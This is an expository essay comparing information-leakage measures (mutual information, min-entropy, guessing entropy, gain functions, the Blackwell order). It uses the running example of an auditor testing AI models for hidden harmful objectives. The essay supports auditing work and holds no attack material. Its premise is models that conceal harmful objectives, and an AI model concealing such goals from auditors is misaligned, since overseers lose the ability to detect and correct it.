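The worry about using mutual information outside communication goes back at least to Kelly (1956). In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, he noted that engineers had designed radar detectors to maximise it, although radar echoes don't carry encoded messages. He considered this unjustified without further analysis, and looked for a situation where mutual information would matter without any coding. He used the example of a gambler who gets advance news of results over a private wire.

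In Kelly's simplest case, the gambler bets at even money on baseball games between equally matched teams. If the wire is always right, the gambler can bet everything and double the money each time. If the wire is sometimes wrong, betting everything still gives the highest expected winnings, but the gambler will eventually lose it all. Kelly's gambler instead maximises the long-run growth rate. If the wire is right 99% of the time, this means betting 98% of the money on each game. The money then grows on average by a factor of 2^0.919 per game, and the exponent equals the 0.919 bits per digit of Shannon's noisy line.

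With more than two outcomes or unequal chances, the gambler should divide the money among the outcomes in proportion to their posterior probabilities. If the odds are fair, meaning that each outcome pays the inverse of its prior probability, the growth rate in bits per bet equals the mutual information. If the odds are not fair but the bookmaker takes no cut, the wire raises the growth rate by the mutual information.

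Suppose someone offers fair odds on the models in the auditor's example, so a dollar on "present" returns $10 if it wins and a dollar on "absent" returns about $1.11. The auditor's money cannot grow in the long run without the test. An auditor who uses the test puts 47% of the money on "present" after a flag and 6.6% otherwise, with the rest on "absent". The money then grows by about 4.6% per model, so it doubles roughly every 15 models.

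No sender chooses X here, but the auditor does need many models, winnings to reinvest and control over the size of each bet. Kelly points out that a gambler who can't reinvest, because his wife allows him only a new dollar each week, should put all of it on the outcome with the highest expected return. For the auditor, that outcome is "present" after a flag and "absent" otherwise, and the average return is $1.35 per dollar, with no logarithm involved.

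### Why information-flow research adopted it

Early research on leaks often concerned an insider who deliberately signals secret data to someone outside, for example by varying a system's behaviour. That insider is a sender in Shannon's sense, so capacity is a natural measure. Clark, Hunt and Malacaria (2007), in *A static analysis for quantifying information flow in a simple imperative language*, studied a more ordinary threat, in which the data's owner does not want it to leak and the attacker is an outsider who cannot choose the secret. They kept mutual information as their measure even though this setting has no sender. An auditor studying a model's hidden objective is usually in the outsider's position.

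One reason was that it agrees with noninterference, the existing standard for a program that leaks nothing. For deterministic programs whose possible inputs all have nonzero probability, they proved that the leakage is zero exactly when the secret input has no effect on the public output. The calculation must account for what the attacker already knows. In their example, a program combines a secret bit X with a random key bit Z, and the output Y is 1 when X and Z differ and 0 when they match. Y by itself is independent of X, so the encryption is perfect, but to someone who knows Z, Y reveals X completely, a leakage of 1 bit. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), covers this case by calculating the mutual information between X and Y for each value of Z and averaging the results.

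A measure of leakage can miss a leak if it ignores what the attacker already knows. Denning proposed comparing the uncertainty about a secret given a public variable's old value with the uncertainty given its new value. Clark and colleagues tested this on a secret number between −16 and 15. The public variable starts as the number's absolute value, and the program replaces it with a code for the sign. The old value leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty and the new value leaves 4, so by Denning's definition nothing has leaked, even though an attacker who remembers the old value now knows the number exactly.

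The other attraction was the chain rule, which divides the information in several observations into steps:

- I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁)

The first reply contributes its own mutual information, and the second contributes whatever it adds for an observer who has already seen the first. A second reply that repeats the first adds nothing. If the first reply is the encrypted bit and the second is the key, the first contributes 0 bits and the second contributes 1. An auditor who examined each reply separately would find no leakage in either, so adding the two results would miss the bit they reveal together.

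The measured leakage still depends on what the attacker believes beforehand. Clark and colleagues give the example of a login program that allows one attempt. If the attacker knows that the password is one of eight colours, all equally likely, the program leaks 0.54 bits. If the attacker knows only that some people choose common words, it leaks about 0.006 bits. If the password is a random 56-bit string, it leaks less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits. They recommend a prior that reasonably reflects the attacker's uncertainty.

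They were less definite about what a positive leakage means. One suggestion was that the remaining entropy indicates how hard the secret is still to guess, since it gives a lower limit on the number of guesses a dictionary attack needs. Fano's inequality also converts it into a limit on the chance of guessing right in one try. Smith agreed that a measure should be zero when nothing leaks, but called this only a sanity check, because it does not show that a program with a larger leakage puts its secret in more danger.

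## When do the two measures disagree, and by how much?

Smith's argument against mutual information relies on two short programs, which Aarhus University's course slides reproduce. The secret is a random 16-bit number, with 65,536 equally likely values. The first program, which we call all-or-nothing, prints the secret if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second, which we call the three-bit program, always prints the secret's last three bits.

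Both programs are deterministic, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the output. The all-or-nothing program prints 1 with probability 7/8 and each of the 8,192 multiples of 8 with probability 1/65,536. Its entropy is 7/8 × log₂ (8/7) + 1/8 × 16, or 2.17 bits. The three-bit program has eight equally likely outputs and an entropy of 3 bits, so it leaks more by this measure.

The all-or-nothing program has the lower mutual information, but an observer with one guess is about 1,024 times as likely to succeed against it. It reveals the secret one time in eight, so the observer's chance is slightly over 1/8. The three-bit program always leaves 8,192 candidates, so the chance is 1/8,192. Min-entropy leakage ranks the two programs in the right order, with 13 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 3 bits for the three-bit program.

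The gap widens with longer secrets. In Smith's general version, the secret has 8k bits and the second program prints the last k + 1 of them. For a 64-bit secret (k = 8), the mutual information is 8.17 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second. But the chance of guessing the secret correctly is 1 in 8 for the first program and 1 in 2⁵⁵ for the second.

The reversal happens because mutual information averages the bits revealed, while the overall chance of a right guess depends on the average factor by which those bits multiply it. Revealing a 16-bit secret in full one time in eight adds only 2 bits to the average number of bits. But each full reveal multiplies the chance of a right guess by 65,536, which adds 8,192 to the average factor. The three-bit program multiplies the chance by 8 every time.

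### Where min-entropy leakage misses a difference

Smith also describes a program that reveals everything except the last three bits. Its min-entropy leakage and mutual information are both 13 bits. The all-or-nothing program has almost exactly the same min-entropy leakage, but its mutual information is only 2.17 bits. An observer with eight guesses always finds the secret after seeing the first program's output, but only about one time in eight after seeing the all-or-nothing program's. But if a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be more dangerous, because the observer can see from its output whether a guess is safe. Smith took this as a sign that no single number can cover every threat, though he still thought the single-guess case was basic enough to serve as a foundation.

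In *Quantifying Information Leakage in Finite Order Deterministic Programs*, Zhu and Srivatsa (2010) extend the objection with two programs, login (an equality test on the secret) and midpoint (a threshold test). Both leak 1 bit of min-entropy if the secret is uniform, but for a 16-bit secret the mutual information is about 0.0003 bits for the equality test and exactly 1 bit for the threshold test. In a later poster, *Quantitative Information Flow Metrics*, Zhu, Srivatsa and Hajek call the equal min-entropy leakage counter-intuitive, because the equality test nearly always reveals almost nothing.

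The tie is correct for an observer with one guess, but it breaks as soon as the observer has a second. With m guesses, the chance is 2m in 65,536 after the threshold test and m + 1 in 65,536 after the equality test, because a "yes" from the equality test adds only one winning case however many guesses the observer has. The table gives the number of secrets, out of 65,536, that an observer would find:

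| Output | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage | Found with one guess | Found with ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 2.17 bits | 13.00 bits | 8,193 | 8,202 |
| Last three bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 8 | 80 |
| All but the last three bits | 13 bits | 13 bits | 8,192 | 65,536 |
| Equality test | 0.0003 bits | 1 bit | 2 | 11 |
| Threshold test | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | 20 |

This is a weakness of min-entropy leakage. The limit of m times the vulnerability holds in every row, but it is exact for the threshold test and nearly twice the true figure for the equality test. Equal leakage therefore does not mean equal danger when an attacker has even a few guesses.

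These pairs are not isolated cases. For a deterministic program with a uniform secret, mutual information is the Rényi entropy of the output of order 1, and min-entropy leakage is the Rényi entropy of order 0, which is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Zhu and Srivatsa prove that for any two different orders there are two programs that the orders rank in opposite ways. They construct such pairs from a program with one common output and many rare ones, and a program whose outputs are all equally likely. For example, a program that gives the same output half the time and divides the other half equally among 64 other outputs has 6.02 bits of min-entropy leakage and 4 bits of mutual information. A program with 32 equally likely outputs has 5 bits of each.

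One proposed way to settle such conflicts is to let the secret grow longer and measure how fast the probability of the most common output approaches 1. For the equality test it approaches 1, while for the threshold test it stays at 1/2, so the threshold test leaks more. The method gives consistent answers for every order above 0, but it doesn't reconcile the two measures because it excludes order 0, which is Smith's measure. It also requires the number of outputs to stay fixed as the secret grows, which excludes the all-or-nothing program.

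### A floor under the observer's chances

The measures are not unrelated, however. The entropy that remains after an observation sets a minimum on the chance of guessing right:

- V(X|Y) ≥ 2^(−H(X|Y))

The proof starts with a single observation. The entropy of its posterior is an average of surprisals, so it is at least the smallest surprisal, which belongs to the best guess. If the posterior has an entropy of 3 bits, for example, the best guess has a surprisal of at most 3 bits and therefore a probability of at least 1/8. In general, if the entropy is z bits, the best guess has a probability of at least 2^(−z). Because 2^(−z) is convex and the average of z over observations is H(X|Y), the average probability of the best guess is at least 2^(−H(X|Y)).

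Santhi and Vardy, in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound*, prove the same result with a longer proof that uses the probability that two independent draws from the posterior match. They wanted to replace Hellman and Raviv's earlier limit, under which the probability of a wrong guess is at most half of H(X|Y). With more than four equally likely values, half the entropy exceeds 1 and the earlier limit is useless, while the newer one gives the exact answer. For a property with two values, the earlier limit is better. In the auditor's test at a 10% prior, H(X|Y) is 0.404 bits and the true chance of a right guess is 90%. Hellman and Raviv's limit puts that chance at 80% or more, and Santhi and Vardy's at 76% or more.

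A lower bound on the observer's chance of success is of little use to a developer, who needs an upper bound to claim that a secret is safe. After the all-or-nothing program runs, 13.83 bits remain, which implies only that the observer's chance is at least 1 in 14,600, while the true chance is 1 in 8.

### Uniform and skewed priors

Taking logarithms in the inequality above shows that the min-entropy remaining after the observation is at most H(X|Y). With a uniform prior, Shannon entropy and min-entropy both start at log₂ n, so:

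- with a uniform prior, min-entropy leakage ≥ I(X;Y)

The two measures are equal when every observation leaves the same number of equally likely candidates, as with the three-bit program. Otherwise min-entropy leakage is larger. For the auditor's test, when half the models have the behaviour, min-entropy leakage is 0.43 bits and mutual information is 0.14 bits.

No fixed multiple of mutual information is an upper bound on min-entropy leakage. Issa and colleagues consider a property with two equally likely values and a test that is wrong with the same probability for both. If the test is right 51% of the time, the min-entropy leakage is about 0.029 bits and the mutual information is about 0.00029 bits, so the leakage is about 100 times as large. If the test is right 50.1% of the time, the leakage is about 1,000 times as large. This ratio grows without limit as the test's accuracy approaches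 50%.

When the prior is skewed, either measure can be larger. At a 10% prior, the auditor's test has 0.065 bits of mutual information and no min-entropy leakage. For this test, min-entropy leakage is larger when between about 26% and 58% of models have the behaviour, and mutual information is larger outside that range.

Mutual information can also far exceed min-entropy leakage. This happens when the output completely reveals the earlier property, which has one value at probability 0.5 and a thousand others sharing the rest. The observer's chance of guessing right only doubles, from 0.5 to 1, so the min-entropy leakage is 1 bit, while the mutual information is about 6 bits. For an observer who wanted to know which of the thousand rare values was present, the larger figure better describes what happened.

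*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) notes that a channel's min-entropy leakage is largest under a uniform prior. Issa and colleagues show that mutual information cannot exceed this maximum either, whatever the prior. The auditor's test therefore scores at most 0.43 bits on either measure, however common or rare the behaviour is.

### Fano's inequality

The best-known ceiling on the chance of guessing right, given the remaining entropy, is Fano's inequality. Let E be the probability of a wrong guess, n the number of possible values, and h(E) the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability E. Then:

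- H(X|Y) ≤ h(E) + E × log₂ (n − 1)

The right-hand side is the most that an observer could still have to learn after making a guess. Finding out whether the guess is wrong takes h(E) bits on average. If it is wrong, which happens with probability E, there are n − 1 other values, and identifying the right one takes at most log₂ (n − 1) bits. Since h(E) is never more than 1, a simpler version follows for n above 2:

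- E ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂ (n − 1)

Smith applied this version to the program that copies the last five bits of a random 32-bit number. The other 27 bits remain unknown, so the inequality gives a probability of error of at least 26/32, or about 0.81. The actual probability is above 0.99999999, because 134 million equally likely candidates remain. Fano's inequality would thus allow the observer to guess correctly almost one time in five. The full version only raises the lower bound on the error from 0.81 to 0.82.

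The inequality is the tightest that can be derived from the entropy alone. *The Interplay between Error, Total Variation, Alpha-Entropy and Guessing* (Rioul, 2023) shows that it is exact when one value is more likely than the rest and the rest are equally likely. A 32-bit secret can have 27 bits of entropy because 134 million values are equally likely, or because one value has a probability of about 18% and the other four billion share what is left equally. An observer would guess right about 18% of the time in the second case, so a ceiling on the observer's success rate that depends only on the entropy must be at least that high.

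For the all-or-nothing program in Smith's pair, Fano's inequality gives an error of at least 0.80, reasonably close to the true 0.875. For the three-bit program, it gives an error of at least 0.75, but the true error is 0.9999. Someone who relied on these lower bounds would wrongly conclude that the all-or-nothing program was safer.

When the secret has only two possible values, log₂ (n − 1) is zero and the full version of the inequality reduces to H(X|Y) ≤ h(E), which is much more informative. In the auditor's test at a 10% prior, it limits the chance of a right guess to 92%, only two percentage points above the actual chance. The inequality is weak mainly for secrets with many possible values.

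### Absolute gains

Mutual information also limits how many percentage points an observation can add to the observer's chance of guessing right, and this limit doesn't depend on the number of values. The limit comes from comparing the true joint distribution of the property X and the observation Y with one that makes them independent, as if each observation came from a different, randomly chosen model. X has the same probabilities in both distributions, and so does Y.

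Under the true distribution, the observer's best guess after seeing Y matches X with probability V(X|Y), by definition. Under the independent distribution, Y gives no information about X, so this guess is right with probability at most V(X). The gain in vulnerability, V(X|Y) − V(X), is therefore at most the difference between the probabilities of a correct guess under the two distributions. The largest difference in probability over all events is the total variation distance, d, so the gain is at most d.

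Pinsker's inequality connects d to mutual information:

- I(X;Y) ≥ (2 / ln 2) × d²

The factor ln 2 converts natural units into bits. The same inequality serves in cryptography to turn a small mutual information between a message and what an eavesdropper receives into a small total variation distance, as in *Cryptographic and Information-theoretic Security Capacities for General Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channels* (2026). Rearranging it gives:

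- V(X|Y) − V(X) ≤ √((ln 2 / 2) × I(X;Y)), or about 0.59 × √I(X;Y)

For the auditor's test at a 10% prior, the mutual information is 0.065 bits, so the test can add at most 0.15 to the chance of a right guess, but it adds nothing. When half the models have the behaviour, the limit is 0.22 and the gain is 0.175. For the two-valued test that is right 51% of the time, the limit and the gain are both 0.01 to several decimal places, so the square root in the limit is unavoidable. Once the mutual information passes about 2.9 bits, as it does for the three-bit program, the limit exceeds 1 and is useless.

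A small mutual information therefore limits the absolute increase in an observer's chance of guessing a secret, but not the factor by which that chance grows. Suppose an assistant holds a random 64-bit key and prints it in one reply in a million, and its other replies do not depend on the key. The mutual information is 64 millionths of a bit. By the inequality, one reply cannot raise the observer's chance of guessing the key by more than about half a percentage point, and the real increase is one in a million. But the chance beforehand was 1 in 2⁶⁴, so it has grown by a factor of 18 trillion, which is a min-entropy leakage of 44 bits. That may be an acceptable risk for a single user, but a service that holds a hundred million such keys and sends one reply for each would expose about a hundred of them.

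How much this matters depends on how many values the property has. With n values, V(X) is at least 1/n, so the ratio V(X|Y) / V(X) is at most 1 plus n times the absolute gain. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, a mutual information of 0.01 bits limits min-entropy leakage to 0.16 bits. For a four-digit number, the same argument limits it only to 9.2 bits, out of a possible 13.3. An auditor can reasonably cite a small mutual information as evidence that a test reveals little about a yes-or-no property, but it is weak evidence that a password is safe.

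### The number of guesses

So far the observer has had one guess, or a fixed number. An attacker who can check guesses may simply keep going until one is right, trying the values in order of decreasing probability. The average number of guesses this takes is called the guessing entropy, G(X|Y), and James Massey gave a lower limit for it in 1994:

- G(X|Y) ≥ 2^(H(X|Y) − 2) + 1, if H(X|Y) is at least 2 bits

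For the program that copies five bits out of 32, the limit is about 34 million guesses, half the true average of 67 million. Rioul (2021), in *Variations on a Theme by Massey*, improves the limit to 2^(H(X|Y)) / e + 1/2, where e is about 2.718, and removes the condition on the entropy. That raises it to 49 million in this case. For the 16-bit examples, the limits and the true averages are:

| Output | Mutual information | Massey's limit | Rioul's limit | True average |
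|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality test | 0.0003 bits | 16,382 | 24,105 | 32,767.5 |
| Threshold test | 1 bit | 8,193 | 12,055 | 16,384.5 |
| All-or-nothing | 2.17 bits | 3,645 | 5,363 | 25,088.6 |
| Last three bits | 3 bits | 2,049 | 3,014 | 4,096.5 |
| All but the last three bits | 13 bits | 3 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

Mutual information ranks Smith's original pair correctly for an attacker who has to keep guessing. The three-bit program saves that attacker far more guesses on average, because the all-or-nothing program leaves more than 57,000 candidates seven times out of eight. Smith objects that the average is the wrong thing to worry about when the first guess succeeds one time in eight. He is right if a one-in-eight chance of immediate exposure is unacceptable, as it is for most secrets.

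Mutual information isn't reliable even for this kind of attacker. It is higher for all-or-nothing than for the threshold test, but the attacker needs about 8,700 fewer guesses on average with the threshold test.

Massey's lower bound on the average number of guesses has no matching general upper bound. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding*, Massey showed that entropy can be arbitrarily close to zero while the average number of guesses stays constant. For example, if one value has a probability of 99.9% and 2,000 others share the remaining 0.1% equally, the entropy is only 0.022 bits. The attacker nearly always succeeds on the first guess but occasionally needs about a thousand, so the average is about 2. If 2 million other values instead share a probability of 0.0001%, the entropy is almost zero, but the average is still about 2.

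Massey's and Rioul's limits also overstate how much an attacker could gain when very little leaks. Attackers who measure a smartcard's power use or timing often recover its secret key one byte at a time, and each byte has 256 equally likely values. Without any leakage, an attacker needs 128.5 guesses on average. Rioul's limit for 8 bits of entropy is only 94.7, so even at zero mutual information it would allow about a quarter fewer guesses.

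Béguinot and Rioul (2024), in *What can Information Guess?*, remove this gap by deriving the best possible limit for a secret with a fixed number of values, M. They ask which distribution has the most entropy for a given average number of guesses. The answer is one in which each value is less likely than the one before by a constant factor, up to the last of the M values. As the leakage approaches zero, this distribution approaches the uniform one, and the limit approaches the true average of (M + 1)/2. For small leaks from a uniform secret, they find that:

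- guesses saved ≤ about √((M² − 1) / 6 × ln 2 × I(X;Y))

For a byte, this limit is 87 times the square root of the mutual information in bits. A leak of 0.01 bits saves the attacker at most about 8.7 of the 128.5 guesses, and a leak of 0.0001 bits at most about 0.87. As with the limit from Pinsker's inequality, a designer must cut the mutual information to a quarter to halve the attacker's possible advantage.

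Knowing how the leak works can lower the limit considerably. Béguinot and Rioul also study noiseless leaks, in which the attacker sees the exact value of a randomly chosen function of the byte. For example, the attacker might rarely see the whole byte and otherwise see nothing. With 0.01 bits of mutual information, such a leak saves between 0.16 and 0.88 guesses, while the general limit allows up to 8.7.

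Min-entropy leakage predicts this kind of effort no better. For very small leaks from a byte, the same min-entropy leakage can save the attacker very different numbers of guesses, with the largest saving 255 times the smallest. A leakage of 0.001 bits, for example, can save anywhere from 0.0003 to 0.09 guesses. The saving is smallest when the output makes one value slightly more likely than all the others, and largest when it makes one value less likely than all the others.

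## What if one right guess is not what matters?

Min-entropy leakage measures an observer's chance of naming the exact value of a hidden property in one guess. Auditors often have a different goal. They may only need to know whether a model's objective is harmful, or they may have to decide whether to release the model, where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. In 2012, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Smith extended guessing vulnerability to goals like these. They replaced "right or wrong" with a gain function, a table that scores each possible action for each true value of X.

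### Gain functions

Let g(w, x) be the worth of action w when X = x. An observer who has seen nothing should choose the action with the highest expected gain under the prior. After seeing y, the observer should do the same with the posterior. This gives three definitions that parallel the earlier ones:

- prior g-vulnerability: V_g(X) = the maximum over w of the sum over x of P(x) × g(w, x)
- posterior g-vulnerability: V_g(X|Y) = the sum over y of the maximum over w of the sum over x of P(x, y) × g(w, x)
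- g-leakage: log₂ (V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X))

If the actions are the values of X, and the gain is 1 for the true value and 0 for any other, V_g is the ordinary guessing vulnerability and g-leakage is min-entropy leakage.

Other tables describe other goals. In the lecture slides *Quantitative approaches to information protection* (2014), an observer who wants to know roughly where someone is gains 1 minus the distance between the guess and the truth. An observer who wants part of a secret gains 1 for getting its leading digits right. For an observer with three tries at a password, each action is a set of three passwords, and the gain is 1 if the set contains the right one. Likewise, for an investigator with ten guesses at a model's hidden behaviour, each action is a set of ten guesses.

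Gain functions can also penalise wrong guesses and let the observer abstain. The slides use this to separate two programs with almost equal min-entropy leakage. The first reveals all but the last three bits of a secret, and the second, the all-or-nothing program, reveals the whole secret one time in eight. Suppose a right guess is worth 1, a wrong guess −1 and no guess 0. After the first program, the best guess is right one time in eight, so guessing has an expected gain of 1/8 − 7/8 = −3/4. The observer should therefore abstain, which gains 0. After the all-or-nothing program, the observer guesses only when the program has revealed the secret, for an average gain of 1/8. With eight tries and no penalty, the observer gains more from the first program, as the earlier comparison showed.

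With these penalties the prior g-vulnerability is 0, so the ratio in the definition of g-leakage is undefined. Alvim and colleagues avoid this in their 2019 paper by allowing only gain functions whose vulnerabilities are never negative. Scoring 1 for a right guess, 0 for a wrong one and 1/2 for abstaining expresses the same preferences and gives the all-or-nothing program a g-leakage of 0.17 bits. Adding a constant to every gain would change the number of bits but not the observer's best decisions. The difference V_g(X|Y) − V_g(X) is unaffected by such a constant, but it depends on the unit in which gains are expressed. If no gain is negative, g-leakage cannot exceed the channel's min-capacity, which is its largest min-entropy leakage under any prior.

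### Mutual information as a gain

Mutual information belongs to the same family. The actions are now forecasts that assign a probability q(x) to every value of X, and the gain is log₂ q(x), the negative of the forecaster's logarithmic loss. Observing Y raises the highest expected gain by I(X;Y). Adding log₂ n to every gain keeps the vulnerabilities from being negative and doesn't change this increase.

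Min-entropy leakage scores a guess as right or wrong and compares the results before and after the observation as a ratio, while mutual information scores a forecast and takes the difference. The scoring explains why only min-entropy leakage ignores some observations. For any gain function, an observation has value only if it can change the best action. An observer with two possible guesses often has no reason to switch, but a forecaster can choose any probability between 0 and 1, so every change in the posterior changes the best forecast.

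The average number of guesses needed to find a secret can also be expressed with a loss function. Each action is an order in which to try the values, and the loss is the position of the true value in that order.

### Accepting or rejecting a model

The auditor's test described earlier flags 40% of models that have a hidden behaviour and 5% of those that don't, and one model in ten has it. Suppose the auditor must now accept or reject each model. Rejecting a good model causes a loss of 1 unit, and accepting a bad one causes a loss of c units. Without the test, the auditor can accept everything, for an average loss of 0.1 × c per model, or reject everything, for an average loss of 0.9. With the test, the auditor can also reject only the flagged models, for an average loss of 0.045 from good models flagged by mistake plus 0.06 × c from bad ones missed.

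| Cost of accepting a bad model | Accept all | Reject all | Reject if flagged | Saving from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.900 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.645 | 0.255 |
| 20 | 2.000 | 0.900 | 1.245 | 0 |

If accepting a bad model and rejecting a good one carry equal losses, the test is worthless, because the auditor should accept every model whatever the result. If accepting a bad model carries 10 times the loss of rejecting a good one, the test cuts the lowest expected loss from 0.9 to 0.645. At 20 times, the test is worthless again, because even a model without a flag has a 6.6% chance of being bad, which is high enough that the auditor should reject every model.

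The test is useful when c is between 1.125 and 14.25, and most useful when c is 9, where accepting everything and rejecting everything have the same expected loss. Its mutual information is 0.065 bits and its min-entropy leakage is zero for every value of c, since neither measure takes losses into account. A developer who reported either number would leave out what the auditor most needs to know, which is when the test is useful.

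Unequal costs have the same effect on the decision as a different prior. When c is 10, the bad models have a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the good ones 0.9, so the auditor should decide as if costs were equal and 1/1.9, or 53%, of models were bad. When c is 20, the equivalent share is 69%. As shown earlier, the test changes the best guess only when this share is between 11% and about 61%, so it can change the auditor's decision when c is 10 but not when c is 20.

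### When one probe is always better

Suppose a second test flags 60% of bad models and 20% of good ones. If the loss c from accepting a bad model is 10, the expected loss is 0.58 with the second test and 0.645 with the first. If c is 3, the second test doesn't reduce the expected loss, while the first reduces it by 0.075. The first test has the higher mutual information (0.065 bits against 0.048), even though the second is the better choice when c is 10.

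Some choices between tests don't depend on the costs or the prior. Consider a third test that flags 35% of bad models and 10% of good ones. An auditor who has the first test can reproduce these rates by randomly keeping about 78% of its flags and randomly flagging about 6% of the models it passed. The auditor can therefore do anything with the first test that the third would allow, and never has a reason to prefer the third. More generally, if adding noise to the results of probe B gives the same channel as probe A, then B is at least as good as A for every prior and every gain function.

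The converse is also true, though harder to prove. If B is at least as good as A for every prior and gain function, then A is equivalent to B with added noise. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for two hypotheses and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the general result and extended it to experiments with infinitely many outcomes. With two hypotheses, the rates of false alarms and misses are enough to make the whole comparison. Neither of the first two tests can reproduce the other's rates. To catch 60% of bad models, an auditor would have to flag 37% of good ones with the first test, but 20% with the second.

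Researchers on information flow came to the same question independently and called it the Coriaceous Conjecture. McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2014) proved it in *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering* with a geometric argument. Suppose B cannot simulate A. The entries in A's table can be treated as the coordinates of a point. The tables that B can simulate form a closed convex set, since a mixture of two ways of adding noise is itself a way of adding noise. A lies outside this set, so a flat surface separates the two. The surface's coefficients give a gain function with one action for each output of A. Under a uniform prior, an observer with this gain function does better with A than with B.

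A gain function built this way can look arbitrary. Smith (2014), in *Connections between g-leakage and the Dalenius desideratum*, gives one with entries such as 153/296 and asks why anyone should care about it. His answer generalises the reweighting in the accept-or-reject example. If no gain is negative, multiplying each gain g(w, x) by P(x) and dividing by the total of these products gives a joint distribution of X and a new secret, W. The g-leakage of X equals the min-entropy leakage of W, because the total cancels out of the ratio. Hidden properties can be correlated with many other facts, so protecting those facts against a single guess means considering every gain function, including the odd ones.

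Deterministic programs are simpler to compare. Suppose one program prints a person's country of birth, and another prints the country and, for Americans, the state. Erasing the state turns the second output into the first, so the second program is at least as revealing for any purpose. McIver and colleagues cite a theorem that one deterministic program never leaks more than another, under any prior, exactly when merging the second program's outputs in this way can produce the first's. The theorem holds for leakage measured by mutual information, min-entropy or the number of guesses. It does not extend to probabilistic channels, which include language models.

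### Naming an objective or detecting a harmful one

McIver and colleagues show this with two small channels. To put them in an auditor's terms, suppose that a model has one of three objectives, of which x₁ and x₂ are harmless and x₃ is harmful. Probe A has two possible results and probe B has three:

| Objective | A: z₁ | A: z₂ | B: y₁ | B: y₂ | B: y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (harmless) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
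| x₂ (harmless) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₃ (harmful) | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Probe A gives no help in telling the harmless objectives apart. Each result of probe B rules out one objective and leaves the other two as they were. If the three objectives are equally likely, the probes compare as follows:

| | No probe | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of naming the objective | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
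| Chance of saying correctly whether it is harmful | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information with the objective | | 0.12 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Mutual information with whether it is harmful | | 0.12 bits | 0.25 bits |

B is better for identifying the objective, but A is better for telling whether it is harmful. B does not improve the guess about harm at all. After y₁ the auditor is certain that the objective is harmless, but that was already the best guess. After y₂ or y₃, harmful and harmless are equally likely.

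Someone measuring only the leakage of x would not have found this weakness under any prior. McIver and colleagues verified that A's min-entropy leakage never exceeds B's, whatever the prior. A's mutual information never exceeds B's either. A's two kinds of row overlap by 7/12, so its result is equivalent to learning whether the objective is harmful 5/12 of the time and seeing pure noise otherwise. It therefore provides at most 5/12 of the entropy of that yes-or-no fact. For a given probability of x₃, B provides the least information when one of the harmless objectives is impossible. Even then, it identifies the objective half the time and so provides half of that entropy.

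Yet B cannot simulate A. To match A's rows, an auditor would have to report z₁ with probability 1/4 after seeing y₂ or y₃, and with probability 13/12 after seeing y₁, which is impossible. By Blackwell's theorem, A is therefore better for some purposes, such as detecting the harmful objective.

*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains how a signal with more information about a secret can lead to worse decisions. In one example, the secret S takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The observer earns 1 for correctly betting on the value of S when it is 1 or 2, and nothing when it is 0. The observer earns 3/8 on average with a signal that has 0.66 bits of mutual information with S, but 1/2 with a signal that has only 0.31 bits. Much of the information in the first signal is about whether S is 0, and no bet earns anything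 in that case.

Any claim about harm requires redefining X as "harmful or harmless" and measuring leakage about that, but this doesn't settle which probe is better. A gives the auditor a better chance of correctly guessing whether the objective is harmful, while mutual information is still higher for B because it reflects the certainty that follows y₁. That certainty is valuable if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose that accepting a harmful model incurs a loss of 10 and rejecting a harmless one incurs a loss of 1. With A, the auditor should reject every model, for an average loss of 0.67. With B, the auditor can safely accept the third of models that produce y₁, which halves the average loss to 0.33.

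A tool's success at identifying objectives is thus weak evidence that it can detect harmful ones. *AuditBench*, for instance, scores an investigator's guesses about which behaviour a model has. The best tools for that task may not be the best for deciding whether a model has any dangerous behaviour, so a developer who wants to claim that a tool is good at the latter should test that directly.

### What may count as a vulnerability

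There are many possible gain functions, but Alvim and colleagues start from two conditions that any measure of a prior's vulnerability should meet. It should be convex, so that learning which of two lists a password came from never hurts an attacker on average. It should also be continuous, so that a tiny change in the probabilities never causes a jump in vulnerability.

They prove that the measures meeting both conditions are exactly the g-vulnerabilities. The expected gain from any single action is a linear function of the prior, and V_g is the upper edge of these lines, so it is convex. Conversely, any continuous convex function is the upper edge of its tangent lines, and each tangent gives the gains for one action. Some measures, such as the logarithmic score, need infinitely many actions.

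Requiring continuity rules out some measures that sound sensible. Suppose an auditor counts a property as exposed only when the best guess is at least two-thirds likely to be right. If that probability is 0.7, the property is exposed. If an observation is then equally likely to move the probability to 0.5 or 0.9, the property is exposed only half the time afterwards, so the observation appears to have made it safer. The measure is neither continuous nor convex.

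For the vulnerability after an observation, the paper considers three further axioms:

- Noninterference: an output that is independent of the secret leaves its vulnerability unchanged.
- Monotonicity: observing an output never reduces vulnerability.
- Data processing: adding noise to an output, or merging several outputs, never increases vulnerability.

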